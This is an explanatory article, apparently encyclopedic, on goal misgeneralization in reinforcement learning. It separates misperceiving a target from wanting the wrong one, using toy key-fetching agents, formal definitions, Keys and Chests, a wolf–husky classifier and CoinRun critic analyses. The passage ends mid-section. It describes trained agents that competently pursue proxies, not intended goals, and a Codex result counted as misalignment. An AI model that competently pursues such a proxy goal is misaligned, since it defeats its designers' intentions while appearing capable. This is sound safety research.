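# Goals tied to perceptual cues, and whether choosing the wrong target is an error of perception or of goal

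## How a trained agent comes to find its target by a cue

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program by reward. The program, which researchers call an agent, acts inside an environment such as a video game, a simulated maze or sometimes, for a robot, a real room. At each step it receives an observation (often the pixels of an image), takes an action and gets a single number, the reward. Nobody shows it the right action. Over many attempts, a training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the agent so that it collects more of them.

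The algorithm adjusts the policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. The weights start at random values, so the agent's first actions are haphazard. When it happens to get a reward, the algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the actions leading up to the reward become more likely the next time the input looks similar. After enough of these shifts, the agent becomes skilled at the task.

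Two scenes can look similar in their colours, the shapes they contain or the positions of objects, and the reward does not determine which similarity counts.

### A reward for touching yellow keys

Suppose a designer wants an agent that fetches keys. She builds a thousand simulated rooms, puts one key in each, and gives the agent a reward of 1 for touching the key and 0 for anything else. Every key happens to be yellow, and nothing else in the rooms is. The agent soon learns to walk straight to the key wherever it is.

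The reward function she intended, R, gives 1 when the agent touches a key, and another, R′, gives 1 when it touches something yellow. In her thousand rooms, R and R′ give the same reward at every step, so a second designer who wanted yellow things and used those rooms would give the algorithm the same rewards. If both designers started from the same random weights and used the same sequence of random choices, they would end up with identical networks. More training in those rooms cannot distinguish R from R′, because the agent receives only a 1 after the touch, with no information about which feature earned it.

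When the agent is in a room with a blue key and a yellow ball, R rewards it for choosing one and R′ for choosing the other, and the policy has to determine where the agent goes.

In this example, the key is the target, the thing the designer meant the agent to reach. In other cases, an instruction or natural selection sets the target. Yellow is a possible cue, a perceptible feature such as a colour, shape, place or direction by which an agent finds its target. The detector is the part of the agent that turns input into a signal that a target is present, or where it is. It need not be a separate component that an engineer could remove. A proxy is something that accompanied the target in training but may not accompany it later. Yellow is a proxy because of how the designer furnished the training rooms, and it becomes a cue only if the policy comes to rely on it. The room with the blue key is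 out-of-distribution, which means that it differs systematically from the situations met in training, beyond the ordinary variation between rooms. An agent that walks up to the yellow ball commits target misidentification, which means that it goes competently to something that has the cue but is not the target.

In animals, too, reward can leave open which feature guides behaviour. In *Attention in the pigeon*, Wilkie and Masson (1976) showed pigeons a white triangle on a red background and a white circle on a green one, and rewarded pecking with grain for only one of the two. Once the birds pecked only at the rewarded combination, the experimenters showed them red, green, triangle and circle separately, without giving any grain. Each bird pecked almost exclusively at the colour from the rewarded pair, although the shape had predicted the grain just as well. This does not establish that the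 birds had learned nothing about shape, and Wilkie and Masson themselves questioned the simple reading of the result. Researchers can use the same procedure on machines, separating the features to see which one the behaviour follows.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Target misidentification is a form of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that an AI can learn a goal that appears correct during training but turns out to be wrong at deployment, even when the designers have specified their goal perfectly. The designer in the key example made no mistake in her reward, which the agent received only for keys.

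In capability misgeneralization, by contrast, the agent loses competence in new situations and pursues no goal well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, it often shared the space with a partner bot that visited them in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner, whose path served as a cue to the next sphere. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it capably past every obstacle, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than random movement would have. The agent observed its past rewards throughout, so its input included evidence that something was wrong.

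Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the distinction into a formula. They call the reward used in training the intended objective. The behavioural objective is the goal that the agent's behaviour appears to optimise, whatever the network represents inside. On their definition a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in an out-of-distribution test environment, it earns low reward and the following inequality holds on average over the trajectories τ (the sequences of states and actions) that it produces:

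$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The two sides are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The left side is a sum over the goals an agent might have. Each goal R contributes its prior plausibility, η(R), multiplied by p(τ | R), the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the observed path τ. A common choice is to make a path's probability increase exponentially with the reward it collects under R. The right side is the same kind of sum over "devices", which are policies that map inputs to outputs without having been optimised for anything. The left side therefore measures how well the path fits the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing a goal, and the right side measures how well it fits the hypothesis that the agent is following an arbitrary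 rule. If the left side is larger, the same quantities also give a probability for each candidate goal, proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent can move up, down, left or right and each accessible square is a possible goal. They used the negative log-probability of the paths to score how well each policy fit as an agent and as a device, with lower scores meaning a better fit. A policy that kept walking to the goal's training location scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. A policy that had memorised one route, and behaved randomly once the start moved, scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so it was narrowly a device. A policy that found the goal anywhere scored 10.5 as an agent and 30.5 as a device. Comparing the two scores therefore distinguishes a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal from an incompetent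 one, and the low-reward condition distinguishes it from a successful one.

The definition is hard to apply in practice, as its authors concede, because a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down and the sums soon become intractable in large environments. It makes goal-directedness precise but leaves open how low a reward must be to count as low. The list of goals in the grid-world check also contained only squares, so the method could describe the agent only as heading for a place or for nothing. This matters little in a grid world, but in a room with keys and balls the result depends heavily on which goals the analyst lists.

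Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if engineers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch, perhaps through a little extra training or a better prompt. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour, with no further tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. Shah and colleagues stress that the definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. They also call their account of capability provisional.

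Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent look purposeful and score badly. The main requirement Shah and colleagues add is that the model could have achieved the intended goal. If a purposeful agent could not have done the intended task even with some help, they consider it a failure of capability.

### What lets a proxy in

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that they think are necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail in new environments. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but stop correlating with it in the test environment. The key designer met both conditions, because her thousand layouts taught the agent to navigate, and keys and yellow always appeared together in them.

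Neither condition is hard to meet, since nearly any realistic problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But meeting both does not guarantee that the agent learns the proxy. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others when the data allow several. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies fairly often, because a proxy may involve simpler features than the target or may appear more often, giving the algorithm more to learn from. Yellow is plausibly a simpler feature than the outline of a key, because a single pixel can reveal it, while the outline takes many.

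An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even when training contains evidence against it. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a grid world received a reward of 1 for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields gave protection but no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, and the agent learned to gather shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, the monsters were often all gone after the early steps, but the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. It had been rewarded for apples and never for shields during training, but overvaluing shields hardly reduced its reward in such short episodes.

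*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much reward a policy loses by pursuing a proxy instead of the true goal when little of its training distinguishes the two. The paper calls one configuration of an environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training on it gives no signal against the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount C. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and rewards are scaled so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average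 loss is at most α.

Real training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best possible score, and the share α of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, it may stop at a pure proxy-follower. For example, if one room in a thousand contains both a blue key and a yellow ball, an agent that ignores the difference between them loses at most a thousandth of the available reward. In deployment, where distinguishing levels make up a larger share β, such a policy can fall short of the best by more than βC. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, because it contains no model of inductive bias.

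To find out how likely an agent is to learn the cue instead of the target, one has to train it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to search small mazes for cheese. When the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner, ordinary training produced mice that sought the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was nearly always on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to teach the mouse to seek the cheese. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must collect a coin. These environments are few and simple, so the percentages will not transfer to others, but they suggest that some cues take much more evidence to unlearn than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed fewer levels that separated cue from target when they let an adversary choose training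 levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score. However, an adversary that can only replay levels it has already met does not help if none of them separates cue from target.

### Seeing wrongly or wanting wrongly

The agent in the room with the blue key walks to the yellow ball. It may be seeking keys and have mistaken the ball for one, or it may be seeking yellow things and have made no mistake about the ball. Langosco and colleagues' definition covers both cases equally well, since the path is purposeful and the reward is low either way. In their introductory example, the agent "might not recognize the coin" once the coin has moved, which sounds like a failure of perception, but they count it as a failure of goals. They suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment behaves, and goals to understanding the reward, but telling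 a key from a ball does not fit clearly into either category.

The capability clause of Shah and colleagues offers a little more guidance. If the network discards shape so early that teaching it about blue keys takes as long as training from scratch, the agent lacked a capability. If a handful of examples is enough, it had the capability but used it for something else. However, it is unclear how quickly the agent must learn to count as having had the capability. Even when a handful of examples works, it may have repaired a detector or replaced a goal, and the improved behaviour looks the same in both cases. That improvement therefore doesn't settle whether the agent took the wrong object because it misperceived it or because it had the wrong goal.

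## Key or colour: one wrong choice, two descriptions

Two agents have trained only in rooms where every key is yellow. Each now enters a room with a red key and a yellow ball, and walks to the ball.

Agent A wants keys. Touching a key is worth 1 to it and touching anything else is worth 0. Its detector goes by colour alone, so it gives the ball a probability of 0.9 of being a key and gives the red key only 0.1. If it scores each object by multiplying value by probability, the scores are

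$$\text{ball: } 0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0=0.9 \qquad \text{red key: } 0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0=0.1$$

Agent B sees perfectly. It identifies the ball as a ball and the key as a key, but it doesn't care about shape. A yellow thing is worth 0.9 to it and a red thing 0.1, whatever else they are:

$$\text{ball: } 1\times 0.9=0.9 \qquad \text{red key: } 1\times 0.1=0.1$$

Because the scores are equal, any behaviour that depends on them is the same for both agents. If each step lowers the score by 0.05, both will walk up to 16 steps further for the ball than for the key. If they choose somewhat randomly, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score, both take the ball about 69% of the time. Even over a million such rooms, an observer would see the same preferences, detours and rate of slips in both agents.

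### Behaviour fixes only the combination

The example generalises. Let P(k | x) be the probability with which an agent's detector assigns an object of appearance x to a kind k, and let U(k) be the value that the agent places on that kind. The object's score is

$$S(x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,U(k)$$

P describes the detector and U the preference, but the agent's choices depend only on S, and many pairs of P and U give the same S. An agent halfway between A and B might share A's faulty detector, value a key at 0.5, and add 0.45 for anything yellow and 0.05 for anything red. It would score the ball at 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 and the red key at 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. This agent is partly mistaken about the ball and partly attracted to its colour, but it makes the same choices as A and B.

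Choices do not even determine S completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour, shows that full knowledge of a policy reveals only the differences between the long-run values of actions. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the agent's choices, so an observer can recover at most the gap of 0.8.

Researchers who study human choices make more progress when they assume either people's beliefs or their goals and infer the other. The same paper describes researchers who inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. They could do this because they could reasonably treat the players' reward as known. Others assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and infer what they value. A designer watching the two agents could take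 either approach, because her observations fit both assumptions. She could assume that the agents want keys and infer a detector that is 90% confident about the ball, or assume that they see accurately and infer a preference for yellow.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function from what the person does. They write the person's policy, which specifies what the person would do in every possible state, as π = p(R). Here R is the reward function and p is a "planner" that represents everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and false beliefs. Even if the policy is fully known, any reward function is compatible with it, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores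 the reward and always returns π.

That planner looks contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simpler explanations would not rule it out. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. One very short explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. Another is that the person wants only to take, at each moment, exactly the action they take. A third is that the person wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. A sensible account of someone's biases and aims needs extra information, so it is longer than these. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

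A and B are a milder case, because both pursue what they want sensibly and neither explanation is contrived. But the theorem implies that we cannot tell them apart by observing more behaviour unless we assume something about how beliefs and preferences work.

### A second source of evidence

A natural assumption is that new evidence changes an agent's beliefs but not its goals. Suppose both agents get a sonar that detects whether an object is round or long, with 99% accuracy for both balls and keys.

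Agent A starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the ball is a key. The report "round" is 99 times as likely for a ball as for a key, so the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of one in twelve. For the red key, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the report "long" raises them to 99 to 9, a probability of eleven in twelve. Agent B already knew both shapes and did not need them.

| | Ball, by sight | Red key, by sight | Ball, with sonar | Red key, with sonar |
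|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Agent B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A now turns towards the red key, while B carries on to the ball.

The test works only if A can use the sonar. A network trained only on images has not learned to use a new input, so it may ignore the sonar report and behave like B even though its detector is at fault. A's behaviour can also be described without any false belief. An agent might like yellow or red things that the sonar reports as long and dislike whatever it reports as round, and it would switch to the red key just as A does. The behaviour doesn't rule out this description, though most people would reject it as contrived, since a preference that follows the evidence about keys so closely is hard to tell from a preference for keys.

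A neural network has no marked boundary between P and U, but something like the distinction can reappear inside it. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), by jbkjr and Langosco, is an early online account of the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. In a comment on it, the researcher Jacob Hilton considered why a coin might contribute less to an agent's estimate of value when it lies in an unfamiliar place. The network's internal signal for coins might be weaker there, which would be a change at the "bottom" of the network. Or the signal might be just as strong but count for less in the later layers, at the "top". He guessed that it was a mixture of both.

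### What the standard definitions make of A and B

Both agents show goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it, since both look purposeful and earn little reward. But for A, the same formula assigns the wrong probability to each candidate goal.

Suppose the only candidate goals are "keys" and "yellow things", initially equally plausible, and the only possible paths lead to the ball and the red key. If a path's probability rises exponentially with the reward it collects, as is commonly assumed, an agent that wanted yellow things would take the ball with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73, and an agent that wanted keys would take it with probability 0.27. Each trip to the ball therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "yellow things" by e, and after five trips they are about 148 to 1. This conclusion is correct for B, but A wants keys by construction, so the analyst becomes steadily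 more confident of something false. The calculation uses the reward that each path actually earns, so it cannot account for an agent that is wrong about what is in the room.

Langosco and colleagues mention that these probabilities could also be set by training agents on each candidate reward and recording the paths they take. They consider this too computationally demanding in practice, but it changes the answer. If the agents were trained in the original rooms, rewarding keys and rewarding yellow things would produce the same agents. A trip to the ball would then be equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds would stay at 1 to 1 however often the agent went there.

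Experimenters usually rely on a simpler check. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that their simulated mice still did well on levels where the proxy and the true goal coincided, and that they collected much of the proxy reward on the other levels. They inferred that the mice had kept their skills and were pursuing the proxy. This check is a good way to rule out general incompetence, but it would classify A and B identically, because both fetch yellow keys without difficulty and both go to yellow things when the colour and the key are separated.

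For Shah and colleagues, whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization also depends on whether engineers could quickly tune the agent to do the intended task. In one of their examples, an assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from her past choices. It describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and learns a weight for each feature. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Her recorded choices fit a wide range of weights, and the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, so it books expensive night flights. Shah and colleagues admit that what counts as quick tuning is "a thorny question", but for this example they allow engineers to reset only the three weights. By that standard, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because some setting of the weights produces that choice, but not the itinerary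 with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its features records that. Some setting of the weights also matches Alice's real preferences, so the assistant's failure is a goal misgeneralization.

In this example, the features act as a detector and the weights as a preference, so the rule also applies to the keys. B can perceive shape, and engineers could retune it by moving weight from colours to keys, so its failure is one of goals. A's only relevant feature is its mistaken estimate of how likely an object is to be a key. With a positive weight on that feature, A goes to the yellow ball. With a negative weight, it would go to the red key but also avoid every yellow key. No weight makes A fetch keys in general, so its failure is a lack of capability. If tuning may change only the preference, Shah and colleagues' definition therefore separates A from B, as ordinary language does. Langosco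 and colleagues' definition classes both as goal misgeneralization.

Ordinary tuning of a neural network is less restricted and usually also changes the weights used for perception. If a few rooms with red keys were enough to repair A's detector, A would count as capable of fetching keys. Its earlier trips to the ball would then count as the pursuit of a wrong goal, even though its goal had been to fetch keys all along. If the repair took 200 rooms, when the original training took a thousand, two analysts could reasonably classify A differently.

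Shah and colleagues adapted their notion of capability from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a language model that writes programs. That paper's definition of misalignment has a further condition about perception. A model is misaligned with its user's intentions if it produces something the user does not want, even though it can produce what the user does want and can tell when the user wants one and when the other. An agent that cannot tell a ball from a key would fail this last condition, so its mistake would not count as misalignment. But "capable" here too includes latent capacities that a little extra training could bring out, so one must again decide how much tuning to allow.

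In the paper's own experiment, the researchers placed examples of earlier code before each programming problem. Codex wrote worse programs when those examples contained subtle bugs, even when it was instructed to write correct code regardless. The researchers concluded that the model was misaligned, on the assumption that fine-tuning could easily teach it to detect the instruction. They also thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had worsened its code just by being unfamiliar, because its training data contained plenty of poor code. Both assumptions are plausible, but the conclusion that Codex could tell when it was being asked for correct code depends on them.

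A theorist can stipulate the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training can produce goal misgeneralization whenever two goals call for the same behaviour in training and sharply different behaviour elsewhere. The agent in the proof pursues the wrong goal competently everywhere, and its model of the world is correct in every respect except the utility function. This agent matches B, and the proof doesn't require an agent like A.

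### Changed contrast, a flipped picture and a missed coin

Researchers have not always classified perceptual failures in these experiments the same way. In the slides for a conference talk on their paper, Langosco and colleagues show an agent failing after they corrupted its observations by changing the contrast, and they label this a capability failure. Shah and colleagues gave the same label to their sphere-visiting agent's failure with an upside-down view. In both cases the researchers changed only what the agent saw. Yet Langosco and colleagues count an agent's failure to recognise a coin that has moved as a failure of goals.

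These cases differ in how much of the agent's behaviour survives. Altered contrast or an inverted image changes how everything looks, including the walls and obstacles, so the agent can no longer get around. An agent that misses only the coin still runs and jumps as well as before. The labels therefore reflect how widely the failure spreads, and a narrow enough perceptual fault will look like a change of goal.

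Suppose A and B each have a camera with a narrow fault that swaps red and yellow, and they are in a room with a yellow key and a red ball. The ball looks yellow to both, so they walk straight to it. Their paths are purposeful and their reward is low, so their behaviour meets Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, and the candidate goal that fits it best is "red things". But if the cameras were repaired, both would walk to the yellow key. The fault, much like a change of contrast, has produced an apparent goal that corresponds to nothing in either agent.

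The overlap is visible in some planning agents because they represent their targets explicitly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents that propose targets to themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. Such an agent may hallucinate a target or have a delusion about whether a target is feasible. According to the paper, reducing hallucinations would directly reduce goal misgeneralization. Reducing delusions about feasibility would reduce failures of both goal and capability, because judging feasibility draws on the agent's understanding of its own abilities, and better judgement also leads it to reject bad targets. Hallucinations and delusions are both errors in how the agent represents its situation. They do not match the division between goals and capabilities, which the paper considers a reasonable abstraction for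 describing behaviour.

### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment with keys in which colour plays no part. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It collects keys by touching them, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

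The trained agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them could open nothing and collecting those only delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco suggested instead that the agent had learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. Neither account involves a perceptual mistake. The agent had needed both keys and chests in training, and nothing suggests that it mistook one for the other, so this part of the experiment fits the description of a wrong goal well.

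The agent's behaviour around the inventory is harder to describe. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent learns from the screen's pixels. Occasionally the displayed keys distracted it, and it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving the remaining chests unopened.

If the agent is like Agent A, it wants keys, but its detector cannot distinguish a key in the maze from the picture of a key it already holds. If it is like Agent B, it recognizes the icon as an icon and wants anything that looks like a key. The objective that Langosco and colleagues propose fits only the first reading, because chasing an icon doesn't increase the number of keys collected. If that objective is right, the agent wants keys when it should want open chests, and it is also wrong about where the keys are. The only way to avoid attributing that second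 mistake to it is to describe its goal as approaching key-like shapes, which accounts for both the hoarding and the pursuit of icons.

An agent fitting either description would stay in front of the screen, so the agent's persistence does not favour B. If a person kept reaching for a picture of a key, we would doubt that a false belief was the reason, because they would soon discover that it was only a picture. This agent could not make that discovery, because its network had no memory and received only the current image. In the same place before the same screen, it computed the same action probabilities however many times it had already failed.

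The training conditions probably explain why the icons caused trouble only later. Chests were plentiful in training, so a collected key would soon open one and disappear from the display. The test mazes had more keys than chests, so the icons of the surplus keys remained, and once the agent had cleared the maze they may have been the only key-like things in view. The agent could not have learned to ignore that corner of the display, because it had no memory and needed the display to tell whether it was holding a key.

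The agent in Keys and Chests, like the one with the upside-down view, got stuck towards the top of the scene with rewards still available elsewhere. Shah and colleagues saw nothing coherent in the behaviour of the agent with the upside-down view and called it a failure of capability. In Keys and Chests there happened to be a row of keys in the corner, so an observer could say what the agent was after. Redrawing those icons as numerals would show whether their shape attracted the agent, but not whether the agent was mistaken about them.

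### Wolves, huskies and snow

Shah and colleagues extend the idea of a misgeneralized goal to image classifiers, which take no actions beyond giving a label. One of their examples is a program for telling wolves from huskies. Its builders deliberately trained it on photographs where every wolf was surrounded by snow, and it learned to answer "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" when there was not. Shah and colleagues list its intended goal as detecting wolves, its misgeneralized goal as detecting snow, and its capability as detecting features in images. They treat medical classifiers the same way, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

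It is hard to find anything in the husky classifier that could be called a goal. The program adds up weighted features of the image and outputs "wolf" if the total is high enough. In the terms used for A and B, this total is a detector's output, and there is no U to multiply it by, because the program does not value wolves over huskies and does nothing with the result. "It is bad at detecting wolves" and "it is good at detecting snow" describe the same set of weights. The sonar test does not help here either. In the agents, a report about shape could change a belief without changing a preference, but in the classifier it would be one more term in the sum.

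Shah and colleagues' definition can still classify this error. The classifier used features from a larger, pretrained network, and its builders trained it on only 20 photographs. If those features are good enough to tell the two animals apart, a few more photographs of wolves on grass would correct the classifier. It would then count as capable of detecting wolves, and its error would count as a misgeneralized goal. But one could equally say that the extra photographs had improved its ability to detect wolves.

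Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that failures of capability and of goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, as the husky classifier did. They think a formal distinction is possible in reinforcement learning. But suppose an engineer mounts the classifier on a robot that walks up to whatever it labels a wolf. The robot crosses a snowy field, steps around the rocks and arrives at a husky. It has acted purposefully but earned a low reward, so it meets their definition of goal misgeneralization. Yet the engineer has added only the ability to walk, and the robot's destination still depends on the same weighted sum that sorted the photographs.

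## CoinRun: the coin, the wall and the direction right

The robot with the husky classifier stops at an animal, so an observer can at least ask what the robot took the animal for. In the video game CoinRun, a standard example of goal misgeneralization, the agent runs past its target, the coin, and ends up against a wall, so it is harder to say what the agent was heading for, or whether it was heading for anything.

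### The game and the moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they did not see in training. A program can generate almost unlimited levels, each from a different number. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left. A single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

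Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall, and the episode stopped when the agent touched the coin. As in Keys and Chests, the agent's network had no memory. For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In Shah and colleagues' videos of their own version of the experiment, the agent then stays there until time runs out and earns no reward.

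Counting how often an agent gets the coin can mislead, because the coin often lies in the character's way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, wrote a program that only moved right, with random jumps, and it got the moved coin in 55.50% of levels. The comparison should therefore be with an agent that cannot be looking for the coin. Langosco and colleagues computed how often a policy would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Their agents missed it less often than that, even when the coin had never moved in training, which hints that seeing the coin influenced them slightly. Shah and colleagues found no such effect. They trained ten agents with a different algorithm and a network that had a memory, then tested them with the coin visible and with it invisible, and the rewards were nearly identical. Their comparison is cleaner because only the coin's visibility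 differed.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels was enough to change the behaviour of Langosco and colleagues' agents, but it did not remove the failure entirely. A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco read the chart as showing that the failure fell to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose, and guessed that they had learned that running right was not enough before they became good at anything else. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coin's position over the rightmost fifth of the level, in steps of a tenth of the level's length, and the resulting agents went for coins anywhere.

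These agents show that a network can learn to find and pursue a coin in this game, so the graphics are not the obstacle. But each agent learned from scratch, so their success doesn't show that the agent with the fixed coin could already recognise a coin in the middle of a level, or that engineers could quickly have tuned it to do so, as Shah and colleagues' definition of capability requires.

### Five goals that fit the same run

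The agent might be seeking the end wall, the end of the level, or the place where the coin used to be. It might simply be moving right, or it might be seeking the coin and failing to see it. Writers who summarise the experiment disagree about which of these it learned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as going to the end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems, says that the agents learned directional preferences. Langosco and colleagues call the goal "move right" when they report the result, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as navigating to the right-hand end of the level. Rohin Shah, commenting on the early post, pointed to the wall, which seemed to influence the network more than the coin did.

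In a level with a solid end wall, all but one of these goals would produce nearly the same path, so a writer can attribute any of those to the agent without contradicting the videos. Telling them apart requires a level in which they lead to different places.

| Candidate goal | Coin moved, wall solid | Coin moved, wall permeable |
|---|---|---|
| The coin, if the agent can see it | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
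| The end wall | Passes the coin, stays at the wall | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| The coin's old place | Passes the coin, stays beside the wall | Stays beside the wall or returns there |
| The end of the level | Passes the coin, stays at the wall | Depends on whether the wall counts as the end |
| Moving right | Passes the coin, pushes against the wall | Carries on through the wall |

Langosco and colleagues ran the test in the right-hand column, and also looked inside the network.

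### What the critic responds to

The agents learned through an actor-critic method, which uses a network with two outputs. The "actor" is the policy, which gives a probability for each action. The "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come, with later reward counting for slightly less. During training, the algorithm compares the outcome of an action with the critic's estimate and makes the action more likely if the outcome was better than estimated. After training, the agent chooses actions using only the actor's output.

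To find out what the critic's estimate depended on, Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The error bars don't rule out a small effect, but the stage of the level mattered far more.

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The direction of the influence often makes little sense, and a deadly buzzsaw sometimes appears to raise the critic's estimate, so they looked at the size of the influence and ignored its direction. They concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

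The critic's output is a forecast of reward. Next to a wall with no coin beside it, the forecast is high but no reward follows, so the forecast is false. This is closer to a mistaken belief about where rewards are than to a desire for walls. The actor, not the critic, determines whether the agent heads for walls.

### Through the wall

Langosco and colleagues next made the end wall permeable, so the character could run through it. If the actor's goal had been to reach the states the critic rated most highly, the agent should have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing it. It reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the actor moved the character away from that spot.

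Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to favour the wall. This fits an observation by Armstrong and colleagues, whose agent jumped up and down against a solid wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. A policy that treated the wall as another obstacle on the way right would also behave this way.

The test is weaker evidence against the wall being the goal than it looks. In training, the episode ended at the coin, so the agent never had to decide what to do once it reached the wall, and it never practised coming back from the far side. It could have learned to run towards the wall as a landmark without learning to stop there. The result also leaves open whether the actor keeps moving right or tries to get as far right as possible, because both lead through the wall. A level where the agent has to go left first to reach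 the far right would distinguish the two.

Even so, the actor and the critic clearly respond to different things. Both branch off from the same visual layers, so whatever those layers detect, coin or wall, is available to both, and the difference must arise in how each branch uses it. A plausible reason is that the two were trained to produce different outputs. The critic's estimate should rise as the coin gets nearer, so it had to depend on some sign that the end was close, and the wall served as well as the coin. The actor's choices did not have to depend on such a sign, because in training the agent never had to change direction when the coin came into view.

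There is therefore no single answer to which cue the network learned. Langosco and colleagues add that this kind of mismatch could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic were right about everything. A critic that correctly predicted reward from coins in any position would not make the agent go to them, because the trained agent does not use the critic to choose its actions.

### A coin feature that does not steer the agent

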